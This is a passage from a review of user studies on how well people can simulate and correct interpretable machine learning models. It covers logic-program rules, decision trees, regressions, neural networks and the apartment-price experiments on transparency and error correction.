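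The students saw rules for four relations, each labelled only "p", and answered seven questions about who stood in that relation to whom in a family tree. Some versions included a helper predicate for "parent". Defining a great-grandparent without it takes eight rules, one for each combination of mothers and fathers over three generations. The helper predicate reduces this to three rules, one defining a great-grandparent as a parent of a parent of a parent and two defining a parent as a father or a mother.

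The researchers measured a program's size by counting every appearance of a predicate or variable, which gives the following sizes for their programs.

| Relation | Rules without helper | Rules with helper | Size without helper | Size with helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 36 | 21 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 96 | 24 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 30 | 27 |

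The helper cut the size of the great-grandparent program by three quarters, so it should have made the most difference there if shorter programs were easier to follow. The researchers found only a marginal benefit for that relation (p = 0.09), and only among students who saw meaningless labels in place of "father" and "mother" and answered the questions before trying to name the relation. Across the four relations, the helper was useful in some cases but not others. The study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, because the students were divided among eight combinations of conditions and many scored close to the maximum of seven.

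The programs also called the helper "p1" instead of giving it a meaningful name, so students had to work out that it meant "parent". Lage and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that recognisable intermediate concepts can speed up simulation, but no student saw a recognisable one, and the marginal benefit was in correct answers, not speed.

Students scored higher on all four relations when familiar names such as "father" and "mother" replaced the basic labels "q1" and "q2". The estimated gain was 1.55 points out of seven for grandfathers (p = 0.03) and 1.12 for great-grandparents (p = 0.07). *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) points out that these students were not consistently faster.

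Students who named a relation correctly also answered more questions correctly. For the ancestor relation, they averaged 5.75 out of seven, while those who named it wrongly averaged 3.08. This may only mean that people who understand a program can both name it and use it. Schmid and colleagues had a better test of whether naming itself helps. They told a randomly chosen half of the students to name the relation before answering, and this brought no general improvement. Even so, in a pilot with 16 computer science students, about a third wrote notes on their papers, and some wrote in names for the predicates before answering without being told to.

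A follow-up paper, *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), disguised the grandparent relation as a fictitious chemistry problem. People could not work out the relation from examples, but they could apply it correctly once they had the written rules. Unfamiliar labels therefore make a program harder, but not impossible, to follow.

Later work from the same line of research tries to identify when learned rules help people. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) reports experiments in which rules did harm when they were both complex and mentally demanding to carry out. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) restates the idea as a conjecture that a set of rules brings no benefit unless carrying it out takes less mental work than a solution with fewer helper concepts. The alien rules with explicit chunks would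 fail this condition because they required the same reasoning as the implicit version, plus a search for the name.

### Names in program code

In *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?*, Cates, Yunik and Feitelson (2021) used short computer programs to separate the effect of breaking something long into parts from the effect of giving the parts good names, which neither the alien nor the family experiments do. They wrote each of six mathematical functions in three ways: as one long expression, as several steps with meaningless names such as "tmp1", and as the same steps with meaningful names. In the function for variance, for example, the average was part of the long formula, stored as "tmp2", or stored as "mean". The 113 participants, most of whom had worked as programmers for at least three years, had to give each function a name that described what it did.

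Meaningful names clearly helped with only one function, a test for whether a triangle has a right angle. Success rose from 31% with the long expression to 73% with named steps, and people who answered correctly took about 44 seconds less. This was also the hardest function in its original form. People already recognised the sorting function 95% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. Two of the functions seemed harder to understand with meaningless names than as a long expression, but these differences could be due to chance.

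This fits the alien results fairly well. A definition with an uninformative name gives the reader another thing to look up, and even a good name is worth the extra lookup only when the original is hard to follow. However, recognising what a program does is a different task from working out its output. The word "mean" is a strong clue that a function calculates variance, but it would help much less with calculating the variance of five particular numbers.

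Learning systems that invent concepts do not usually give them good names. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) describes placeholders such as "inv" and proposes using language models to replace them with meaningful names. The kind of experiment that Lage and colleagues proposed could test whether such names make rules faster to simulate.

### Recent studies of rule complexity

Three studies from 2026 are relevant to rule complexity, but none varies the number of rules alone.

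In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) started with a formula for predicting loan defaults that multiplied 42 features, each raised to its own power. They reduced it to a rule with seven features, which predicts a default when some of them are high and others are low. Finance professionals and AI researchers found simplified versions easier to read. However, the shorter rule also drops the powers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of removing 35 features.

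Gill and Qiao (2026), in *Choosing Complexity*, tested whether more complex rules lead to more mistakes when people are paid for correct answers. They had 307 students carry out finite automata, sets of rules for moving between states in response to inputs. The estimated chance of a mistake rose with the complexity of the rules, but less so for students who did well on a reasoning test. This supports the view that screening and instructions kept mistakes down in the alien experiments, but the estimate is indirect. Each student chose between an easier task and a harder, better-paid one and attempted only that one, so the researchers had to model how the student would have done on the other. About a quarter of the choices were poor, and in all of these the student had picked rules that were too complex.

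Memory may matter more than these experiments on rules allowed for. After the think-aloud sessions with wines and mushrooms, Bin Rawshan and colleagues ran a larger study in which 340 people simulated the AI system's answers from a decision tree, a table of weights or a combination of the two. People were less accurate with the tree when they had to recall it than when they could read it, but their accuracy with the weights did not drop. The mushroom tree was more complex than the wine tree, but the two trees also used different data, so the study does not isolate the effect of size.

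The rules stayed on the screen throughout the alien experiments, so participants did not have to memorize them. Miller's argument for chunks was about what people can hold in memory. Naming a concept might therefore still help people remember a rule, even if it slows them down when they can look the rule up.

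## Tree depth and the number of steps in a calculation

As the wine example showed, a person simulating a decision tree needs only the tests on one path, so trees of the same size can take different amounts of work. The number of tests an input passes through is its path depth. Suppose two trees each have seven tests and eight leaves, the endpoints that hold the answers. If the first tree is balanced, every input has a path depth of three. If the second is one long chain with a leaf at every step, path depth ranges from one to seven. Counting only tests or leaves would miss this difference.

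### Counting the steps for one input

Path depth applies only to trees. To compare trees with regressions and neural networks, Slack and colleagues used the runtime operation count, the number of arithmetic and true-or-false operations a model performs on one input. They rewrote each type of model in plain Python and counted the operations as the program ran.

In the researchers' example tree, one input has a path depth of 5 and takes 17 operations, and another has a path depth of 10 and takes 32. Each test on the path takes three operations: fetching a value from memory (which the researchers count as arithmetic), checking whether the program has reached a leaf, and making the comparison that decides the branch. Five tests take 15 operations and ten take 30, which leaves two operations unexplained in each total.

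| Path depth | Arithmetic | True-or-false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| 10 | 11 | 21 | 32 |
| d | d + 1 | 2d + 1 | 3d + 2 |

The two extra operations, one of each kind, are presumably checking the last node, which is a leaf, and fetching the answer stored there.

Within trees, the operation count ranks inputs in the same order as path depth, so it adds no information. It also overstates the work a person does, because someone looking at a diagram can see at a glance whether a box has branches below it. A path of ten tests therefore takes about ten comparisons rather than 32 operations.

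The count is useful only for comparing different types of model, but even there it treats every operation as equal. Checking whether −80 is below a threshold counts the same as multiplying −218 by 0.2.

### Trees, regressions and neural networks by hand

Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid them $3.50 each. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. A logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. In this study, a number above 0.5 meant "yes".

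People saw the tree as a diagram and the regression as a worksheet with a blank for each product and sum, so the regression required only arithmetic. The network used the same kind of worksheet for each of its weighted sums, with one page per layer. In the researchers' published sample, a network with two inputs has two rounds of three weighted sums and then one final weighted sum. Completing this worksheet takes 47 operations by a hand count, compared with 9 for a regression with two inputs.

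Four of the operations on each worksheet were unnecessary. They converted the final total into a number between 0 and 1, which the instructions suggested doing by typing the formula into Google. The result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is positive, so a participant who knew this could have stopped at the total.

The researchers trained the models on invented data, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge of the subject. The data had two, three or five inputs and were simple enough for every model to classify the test cases perfectly. Judging by the pilot studies, a planned version with ten inputs would have taken too long.

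After each simulation, participants saw the same model with one input slightly changed and gave the new answer. They could look at their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. In the sample network, one input goes from −85 to −89, which raises one of the first-round results from 206.54 to 216.22. All three second-round totals stay below zero, and the network replaces negative totals with zero, so the final total remains −4.78 and the answer is still "no". A person who noticed that most of the second-round totals were far below zero could have answered almost at once, without redoing the worksheet.

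The analysis covered the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had fully tried to answer correctly.

| Model | Simulation correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Half the correct answers were "yes" and half the changes altered the answer, so guessing would give about 50% in the first two columns. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, a score of 77% means that 54% knew it. The same calculation gives 27% for the regression, 20% for the network and 7% for the network after the change.

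That last score was not significantly better than chance (p = 0.78 after a Bonferroni correction for 28 tests, about 0.03 without it). This result is better described as a failure to show that people could do the task than as evidence that nobody could.

### Where the operation count works

People took longer as the number of operations rose, most clearly when they first simulated a model. Some spent more than 30 minutes on a network. They took much less time on the changed inputs for all three types of model, which suggests that they reused their earlier calculations.

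Accuracy fell clearly with the operation count only for trees. A survey error removed two of the 32 planned tree questions, so about 31 people answered each of the others. The accuracy for a single question has a standard error of 7 or 8 percentage points, but the researchers could look for a trend across 30 questions with different path depths. For the other two types of model, the operation count did not depend on the input, so the four data sets gave at most four different counts for each type.

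The comparison between model types is hard to interpret because type and operation count changed together, and the counts for regressions and networks did not overlap. If people did worse on networks, the reason could be the length of the calculation or the unfamiliar procedure. Slack and colleagues also suspect that some participants never understood the worksheets, which would hide any effect of length.

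The results suggest that the number of steps does not fully explain how accurately people simulate a model. By hand count, a network takes several times as many operations as a regression, yet simulation accuracy was only 4 points lower, a difference that was not significant after correction. Accuracy fell 13 points from trees to regressions, even though a regression with two inputs takes only nine operations. The type of step probably matters more here than the number. Simulating a tree requires comparisons, while simulating a regression requires multiplying negative numbers and decimals, and one wrong sign can reverse the answer.

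Slack and colleagues tentatively suggest that people struggle with models of more than 100 operations, because participants consistently failed on the largest networks. They tested no other type of model at that size, and say that further work would have to separate the effect of the number of operations from that of using a network. A tree reaches 100 operations at a path depth of about 33, by the formula above. Following 33 comparisons would be tedious, but the study doesn't show that it would be as hard as completing a network worksheet.

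The tree results also don't show whether people made mistakes because they had more tests to follow or because they had to find their way around a larger diagram. The researchers put no limit on the depth of their trees, and the longest paths probably came from the largest diagrams.

### Path depth against the number of leaves

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) separated these two possibilities by changing one property of a tree at a time. The trees sorted animals into seven classes, such as mammals, birds and fish, based on attributes such as whether the animal has feathers or breathes. They had 3 to 11 leaves, with two to four branches at each test.

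The survey had 98 questions in six tasks. The first task, called "classify", was simulation. People read an animal's properties from a table of ten and followed the tree to the animal's class. 69 people completed this task and 52 completed the whole survey. They were data-mining and computing researchers, staff and students in Slovenia and Croatia. The researchers showed them how their performance compared with others' instead of paying them.

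| Task | What people did | Correct | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Gave the tree's class for an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Said which properties must change, stay the same or don't matter for the animal to fall into another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Checked whether the tree agreed with a statement about a class | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover | Found the unusual property of a few animals within a class | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

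The researchers varied "question depth", the depth of the deepest leaf a person needs to reach to answer. In the classify task, this is the path depth. They compared the same people's answers at successive depths in trees with the same number of leaves and branches. People took significantly longer to answer the deeper question in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated it significantly harder in 16.

Adding leaves without changing the path depth had a weaker effect than increasing the depth. It slowed people only when the question was not trivial, and the statistical evidence was generally weaker. This fits the idea that people mostly read the path they need. The extra leaves may still have slowed people on nontrivial questions because the right boxes were harder to find in a more crowded diagram.

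Leaf count mattered relatively more in the validate and discover tasks. To check a statement about all amphibians, a reader may have to find every leaf labelled "amphibian" and trace the path to each. Path depth is therefore a good measure of the work needed to simulate a model, but a poor measure of the work needed to learn what it does in general.

The depth result in the explain task may simply reflect the number of mouse clicks needed to answer. That number was equal to the question depth, so deeper questions would have taken longer even if people understood them equally well. The other tasks needed only one click, so clicking does not explain the depth effect in the classify task.

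### Why accuracy barely changed

None of the tree properties affected accuracy in the classify task. Participants were 97.6% accurate, making only about 50 mistakes in 2,070 answers to 30 questions, so even a real effect would have been hard to detect. Piltaver and colleagues attribute the mistakes to random slips. In the harder tasks, accuracy tended to fall as question depth increased, but the trend was not statistically significant.

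The much lower score for trees in Slack and colleagues' study, 77%, does not contradict this. Their trees had no depth limit, and their example had a path of ten tests, while paths in the animal trees had at most seven. Their participants were members of the general public and had only one tree to practise on. Participants in the animal survey had to answer a test question correctly before each task, and many had worked with trees before.

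Familiar subject matter may also have helped. Readers know that an animal that has hair and gives milk is a mammal, even without following the tree. They could have used this knowledge to correct some mistakes or skip tests. If they did, the survey underestimates how hard it is to follow a long path through a tree about something unfamiliar.

Experience made a difference even with these small trees. Data-mining experts took a median of 13 seconds to classify an animal and were right 99% of the time. Students took about 2 seconds longer and were three times as likely to be wrong. The accuracy gap was wider in the explain task, where experts scored 96% and students 83%.

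### Branching, layout and the shape of the whole tree

More branches at each test can make paths shorter. The researchers combined "lives in water" and "breathes" into one property with three values, so that one test replaced two. In a balanced tree with nine leaves, every path has two tests if they are three-way, and three or four if they are two-way. But each three-way test takes more reading. With path depth and leaf count held constant, extra branches slowed people down on the less trivial questions and made no difference on the easiest ones.

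When people compared a nine-leaf tree with three-way tests to a version with two-way tests, 42% saw little or no difference, and the rest were evenly split over which they preferred.

The evidence on how to display a tree covers only people's preferences, not how quickly or accurately they could simulate it. The researchers drew one tree with shallow branches on the left and deep ones on the right, and a second version with the branches in random order. While 42% of people preferred the ordered version and fewer than 10% preferred the random one, almost half saw no difference. People had used the ordered layout in the earlier tasks, which may have influenced their choice. Their preference for a diagram over a tree written as indented text was much stronger.

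The wording of a question could matter more than any of these properties. In the validate task, a negated statement slowed people down more than extra depth, leaves or branches did.

When the researchers asked people to rate whole trees, the number of leaves became the best predictor of difficulty. Across 11 trees, its correlation with the average rating was 0.97, compared with 0.57 for the depth of the deepest leaf. This makes sense because a person judging a whole tree has no particular input in mind. A developer who used such ratings to choose a model would favour trees with few leaves, even if a larger tree had shorter paths for most inputs.

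Piltaver and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that can take the cases into account. It multiplies the depth of each leaf by a weight and adds up the results:

c₁ = Σ wₗdₗ

Here dₗ is the depth of leaf l and wₗ is its weight. If the weight is the share of cases that end at that leaf, c₁ is the average path depth. The small wine tree at the start of the report has four leaves, at depths 1, 2, 3 and 3. If 70% of wines end at the first leaf, 20% at the second and 10% at the two deepest, the average wine goes through 1.4 tests. If 10% end at the first leaf, 20% at the second and 70% at the two deepest, the average is 2.6. The tree has the same size and shape in both cases, but people using it would do nearly twice as much work in the second.

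With every weight set to 1, the researchers' default, c₁ is 9 for this tree regardless of the cases. It also grows with every added leaf, so it behaves more like a measure of total size. In this form, its correlation with people's ratings was 0.74, lower than that of the leaf count. No experiment in the survey tested whether the weighted version predicts how long people take over a realistic mix of cases. The researchers still recommend putting the most common cases near the top of a tree, which follows from their results on path depth.

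### The same model as a table

A decision table lists combinations of conditions and the outcome for each. In a "single-hit" table, every input matches exactly one entry. Like a tree that branches fully at every level, a table can grow much faster than the number of checks a reader makes. Ten yes-or-no conditions can produce up to 1,024 entries.

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables with trees and rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*. Their participants were business students who had never used any of the formats. The students classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded their accuracy, time and confidence, and the results favoured single-hit tables.

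The experiment also tested seven levels of size, and people tended to spend longer on the more complex tasks, according to *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), which reviews earlier work on displaying rules. This agrees with the results for trees and decision sets, but a step up in size differs between formats. One more yes-or-no condition can double the number of entries in a table while adding a single check for the reader. In a tree, it may add a test to every path or only to one.

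The advantage of tables may also depend on the task. *Visualizing Rule Sets* describes another experiment in which people simulated investment strategies better with trees than with a hierarchical table. In a third experiment, people who had to find the conditions that led to a particular outcome did better with structured text than with trees or tables.

### Formulas and control programs

A mathematical formula can also be drawn as a tree, with an operation such as addition at each branching point and the inputs at the ends. But, as with a regression, a person has to carry out every operation to calculate the result. A formula tree with four levels of two-input operations contains up to 15 operations, whereas someone reading a four-level decision tree makes at most four comparisons. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* used 1,000 randomly generated formulas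 with a maximum depth of 4 and asked people to choose the best estimate of a formula's output or the correct graph.

More recent research on control policies distinguishes a policy's total size from the amount of calculation needed for one input. A control policy chooses an action for each situation, such as which way to push a cart or steer a game character. Developers usually train these policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. This typically produces a neural network, and some researchers then train a shorter program or tree to imitate it.

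In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared about 40,000 such imitations without human participants. They used the time a computer takes to choose one action as a proxy for the work of simulating a policy, and the policy's file size in bytes as a proxy for the work of reading all of it. They first wrote out every operation in Python, because otherwise small and large policies of the same type scored almost the same.

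One of their policies drives a car that must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. If p is the car's position and v its velocity, the policy calculates three scores:

- Push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- Do nothing: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630
- Push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

The policy chooses the action with the highest score. At p = −0.5 and v = 0.01, the scores are about −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the policy pushes right. If the car is moving left, with v = −0.01, the scores are about 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so it pushes left. Each decision takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons. The policy is compact, but most people would need a calculator to follow it.

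The two measures ranked the types of policy differently. Trees ranked as easier than neural networks on time per action, because the computer follows only one path through the tree. On file size, a network could rank as easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters. This matches the two subtypes of simulatability that Lipton suggested.

Kohler and colleagues show that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, which is weaker support than testing the measures on people. A computer multiplies by 30.830 almost as quickly as it compares two numbers, but a person finds the multiplication much harder. A computer's running time therefore probably understates how much easier a tree is for people than a formula. The gap between trees and regressions in Slack and colleagues' study also suggests this.

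They also point out that a person following a control policy would have to reread it at every step until the task ends. Small error rates then compound. If someone had a 97.6% chance of getting each step right, as in the animal survey, and the steps were independent, they would have about a 30% chance of getting 50 in a row right. Experiments that test one output at a time do not measure this compounding.

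Developers already limit the size of programs so that people can understand them, but there is little evidence about where the limit should be. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes scheduling programs that perform better when they are allowed more depth. It follows earlier work in limiting the depth to 4, on the grounds that people find large programs hard to understand. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2021 study in which people successfully analysed a control program and changed it to earn a higher reward. This is a demanding test of understanding, but it does not show how much longer the program could have been before people struggled to understand it.

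In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) asked 50 people to work out the actions of a decision tree that imitated a neural network playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and recorded their accuracy and time over four questions. They used only one tree, so the experiment cannot show an effect of size. The tree's tests also used numbered features, such as "F13", that meant nothing to a reader.

The researchers printed the tree only to a depth of three to keep it readable, but measured how well the full tree played the game. In one printed branch, which ends in action 7, the omitted tests would rarely change the answer, because the network chose that action in 99.7% of the 76,141 recorded situations that reach it. The omitted tests would matter more in branches with a more even mix of actions.

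## Following a model and noticing its errors

The experiments so far mostly tested whether people could reproduce a model's output. But someone who uses a model to make decisions also has to choose whether to accept that output. In their apartment-price study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore measured how well people could predict the model's price, follow it when it was a good guide, and correct it when it was badly wrong.

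The researchers expected people to follow a short model with visible coefficients more closely than a long one with hidden coefficients. They did not register a prediction about which model's errors people would correct better, because people who understand a model might spot its mistakes more easily or might trust it more, but they suspected that visible coefficients would help. People did not follow the short model with visible coefficients more closely, and visible coefficients often made them worse at correcting errors.

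### Following the model on typical apartments

The researchers measured how closely participants followed a model by the deviation |m − uₐ|, where m is the model's price and uₐ is the participant's estimate of the sale price after seeing m. A small deviation is desirable only if the model is more accurate than the person, as it was on the ten typical apartments. In the first experiment, the rounded prices that participants saw were off by about $165,000 on average, according to a calculation from the published data. Participants' estimates were off by $232,000 to $248,000 with a model, depending on the group, and by $331,000 without one. Having a model helped, but participants would have been more accurate if they had copied its prices.

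| Model shown | Deviation, experiment 1 | Deviation, experiment 2 (prices divided by ten) | Deviation, experiment 3 | Weight of advice, experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $155,000 | $14,000 | $123,000 | 0.64 |
| Two features, hidden | $144,000 | $14,000 | $142,000 | 0.55 |
| Eight features, hidden | $151,000 | $14,000 | $131,000 | 0.60 |
| Eight features, visible | $164,000 | $16,000 | $125,000 | 0.64 |

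The registered test compared the visible two-feature model with the hidden eight-feature model and found no significant difference in deviation in the first experiment (p = 0.5) or the second (p = 0.63). The first experiment was large enough to rule out, by a rough calculation from the published figures, an advantage of more than about $10,000 (less than 1% of the average price) for the visible two-feature model. The same two groups differed by $107,000 in simulation error.

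In the first experiment, people rated their confidence a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale for the visible two-feature model's predictions than for the hidden eight-feature model's, but they followed both models equally closely. The second experiment found no clear difference in confidence.

### Weight of advice

Deviation cannot distinguish a person who changed their mind from one who agreed with the model all along. For the third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore recruited 1,000 new people and added a measure from research on advice-taking. If u₁ is a person's estimate before seeing the model's price and u₂ is the estimate afterwards, then:

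weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Suppose the model predicts a price of $1,000,000. A person who changes their estimate from $800,000 to $950,000 has covered $150,000 of a $200,000 gap, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A person who starts at $950,000 and stays there has a weight of 0. Both end with a deviation of $50,000. The weight of advice is undefined when the first estimate already equals the model's price, so the researchers left those cases out. Because the formula ignores direction, it would also give 0.75 to someone who moved from $800,000 down to $650,000.

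The average weight was 0.64 for the visible two-feature model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-feature model, not a significant difference (p = 0.21). A fifth group saw the hidden eight-feature model's prices labeled "Human Expert" and gave them a weight of 0.61, so the label made no detectable difference either.

The registered comparison changes both the number of features and the visibility of the coefficients, which could hide an effect of either one. The study's appendix reports their effects separately. In the third experiment, people gave more weight to the model's price when they could see its coefficients (p = 0.001), whereas the number of features had no clear effect. But in the first experiment, people who could see the coefficients deviated slightly more from the model's prices (p = 0.016). Because these effects go in opposite directions, neither result is a safe basis for a general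 rule.

A post hoc comparison suggests that the visible eight-feature model was the least useful. In the first two experiments, people who saw it followed it least closely and estimated sale prices least accurately. In the first experiment, though, their average error was only $16,000 higher than that of the best group, or about 1% of the average price.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that predicts demand for rental bikes. Accuracy did not differ significantly between participants who saw how the model worked and those who did not (p = 0.09), and participants generally struggled to beat the model.

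### Why the model overprices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

To test whether people notice errors, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model calculates its price as follows:

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

Participants saw a rounded price of $1,500,000 for a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. With only one bathroom, the same apartment would come to $816,000. The model adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, even though they would have to fit into the same space and serve one bedroom. The eight-feature model makes almost the same mistake, pricing the apartment at $1,475,960. It includes the number of bedrooms, but as a separate term in the sum, so each bathroom adds $350,000 however many bedrooms there are.

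The apartment does not exist, so it has no sale price. In the same experiments, one-bedroom, one-bathroom apartments of 750 and 788 square feet sold for $849,000 and $1,170,000. The $1,500,000 figure is therefore very probably too high, but nobody can say by how much.

The researchers also used a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000. The eight-feature model's price was about $90,000 lower than the two-feature model's, so the researchers could not compare deviations between the two-feature and eight-feature groups for this apartment. They put both unusual apartments at the end of the test because people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

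Decision researchers call a similar situation the broken-leg problem. A model may predict very well how often people go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that a particular person has just broken a leg should overrule it. Participants with the two-feature model were in this position because they could see the number of bedrooms, which the model did not use. Those who were shown the coefficients could also see the source of the error, a coefficient of $350,000 per bathroom. The researchers had used that coefficient to find apartments that the model would overprice.

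### What people did with the unusual apartments

The table shows people's average estimates for the invented apartment and for an even stranger one added in the fourth experiment. An estimate further below the model's price is a larger correction. The figures for the first two experiments are averages across the two-feature and eight-feature groups.

| Experiment and apartment | Model's price | Estimate, coefficients visible | Estimate, coefficients hidden | p-value |
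|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: three bathrooms, 726 sq ft | $1.5 million | $1.43 million | $1.31 million | 0.003 |
| 2: the same, prices divided by ten | $150,000 | $141,000 | $127,000 | < 0.001 |
| 4: the same as 1, no warning | $1.5 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | < 0.001 |
| 4: the same as 1, with a warning | $1.5 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million | 0.996 |
| 4: three bathrooms, 350 sq ft, no warning | $1.1 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | < 0.001 |
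| 4: three bathrooms, 350 sq ft, with a warning | $1.1 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million | 0.10 |

In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price. The p-values for those experiments come from tests of deviation, which measures correction imperfectly because it ignores direction. A person who raises $1,500,000 to $1,700,000 has the same deviation as one who lowers it to $1,300,000. This may be why the average estimates in the first experiment differ by about $120,000 while the average deviations differ by only about $37,000, by a rough calculation from the published statistics. For the fourth experiment, the researchers switched to the signed difference, uₐ − m, which avoids the problem.

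Results for the real apartment with two bathrooms also depended on the measure. Deviation did not differ clearly between people who saw the coefficients and people who did not in either of the first two experiments. But people who saw the coefficients made larger errors relative to the actual sale price (p < 0.001 in the first experiment and p = 0.008 in the second). On average, people without any model came closer to the sale price than people with one, although the model had helped on typical apartments.

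In the third experiment, showing the coefficients did not significantly change deviation for either unusual apartment (p = 0.34 for two bathrooms and 0.85 for three). For the apartment with three bathrooms, the estimated effect was close to zero, give or take roughly $27,000. An effect of $37,000, as in the first experiment, is therefore unlikely.

The number of features mattered less consistently. For the three-bathroom apartment, it had no significant effect on deviation in the first experiment (p = 0.29) and a marginal one in the second (p = 0.045). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that feature count had no strong effect and used only two-feature models in the fourth experiment. In the third experiment, however, feature count clearly affected deviation (p = 0.001), though the statistical tables do not give the direction. The three experiments provide no good evidence that a model's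 errors are easier to correct when it has fewer features.

### Information overload and anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed that two factors together explain why visible coefficients did harm in the first two experiments but not in the third. Information overload from the displayed coefficients may have caused people to miss the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, people had already studied and priced every apartment before they saw the model, so they had a better chance of noticing the layout.

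The other was anchoring, in which people keep their estimates close to a number they can already see. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate while their guess of the model's price was still on the screen. People who saw the two-feature model's workings could simulate it well, so they had a high anchor when the model overpriced an apartment. Those with a hidden model guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the strange layout. In the third experiment, the screen instead showed participants their own first estimate, made without the model.

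Anchoring should make visible coefficients most harmful with the two-feature model, the only one for which they improved simulation, whereas overload should make them most harmful with eight features, when there is more to read. In the first two experiments, the harm did not depend clearly on feature count (p = 0.07 and p = 0.13 for the interaction). This gives neither explanation much support on its own, though both effects could have been present and partly cancelled out.

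The fourth experiment, with 800 new participants, did not ask people to guess the model's price, which removed that guess as a possible anchor. Among participants who received no warning, seeing the model's coefficients still raised the average estimate for the 726-square-foot apartment by $110,000, about as much as in the first experiment. The effect can therefore occur without anchoring on a simulated price, although such anchoring may have added to it earlier.

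In the preprint by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, half the participants also saw a red message above each of the two strange apartments. It began "Attention: This apartment has an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms," and participants were asked to take this into account in their predictions. With the message, the difference between showing and hiding the coefficients was no longer significant for either apartment. The researchers take this as support for overload, since the message drew attention to what people might have missed in a crowded display.

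This is weaker support than it seems. Everyone in the fourth experiment had a two-feature model, so the visible formula had only two round coefficients and a fixed amount. In the researchers' pilot, people seemed to remember and reuse those coefficients. If a formula that short can overload a reader, then almost any visible model would, and shortening the model would not solve the problem.

The message could also have worked whatever the cause of the original mistake. It told people what was wrong and asked them to adjust, which would lower the estimates of people who had overlooked the layout and people who had seen it but trusted the model. It even lowered estimates among people who had no coefficients to distract them because the coefficients were hidden, from $1.32 million to $1.27 million for one apartment and from $0.92 million to $0.84 million for the other.

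The gap also did not fully close for the 350-square-foot apartment, where people who could see the coefficients still estimated $50,000 more. Finding a significant gap without the warning and a non-significant one with it does not prove that the warning changed the gap. By a rough calculation, chance could easily produce the change for the 350-square-foot apartment, but not the change for the 726-square-foot one.

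Persuasion is another possible explanation. A person who sees that three bathrooms account for $1,050,000 has a reason for the high price and may accept it. The researchers raised a similar idea before the first experiment, noting that understanding a model might lead people to follow it. A study could separate persuasion from overload by asking participants afterwards how many bedrooms and bathrooms the apartment had. People who remembered this and still accepted the price could not have overlooked the layout.

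Comments from another experiment fit both accounts. *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024) gave people different amounts of detail about how an AI system had turned questions into database queries. Some participants who saw the most detail complained that the length of the steps made it hard to tell correct results from incorrect ones. One who saw a medium amount found the system often wrong "but still convincing". These individual remarks don't test either account.

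### Caveats and proposed remedies

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that a participant who made a large correction didn't necessarily understand why the model was wrong. They add that participants may have distrusted the two-feature model because it left out six facts they could see, and nobody had told them that adding those facts would barely improve it.

The researchers suggest three changes to how people see models:

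- Warn people when a case is unusual, perhaps by training a second model to detect such cases.
- Ask people for their own estimate before they see the model or its prediction.
- Hide the model's internals until someone asks to see them.

The fourth experiment tested only an ideal form of the warning, which the researchers wrote by hand and showed for both strange apartments and no ordinary ones. An automatic detector would miss some unusual cases and raise false alarms on others, and people might learn to ignore it. The third experiment's results are consistent with a benefit from asking for people's estimates first, but that experiment also used different training and left out the simulation step, so the benefit can't be attributed to asking first alone. None of the experiments let people choose when to see the coefficients.

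The researchers do not conclude that models should be opaque. Policy makers may need to check that a model used in court does not rely on race, and developers can find faults more easily when they can inspect the calculation. People might also be more willing to use a simple model. In these experiments, simple models helped about as much as the others on typical cases, so wider use could improve decisions overall.

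### Knowing what an explanation leaves out

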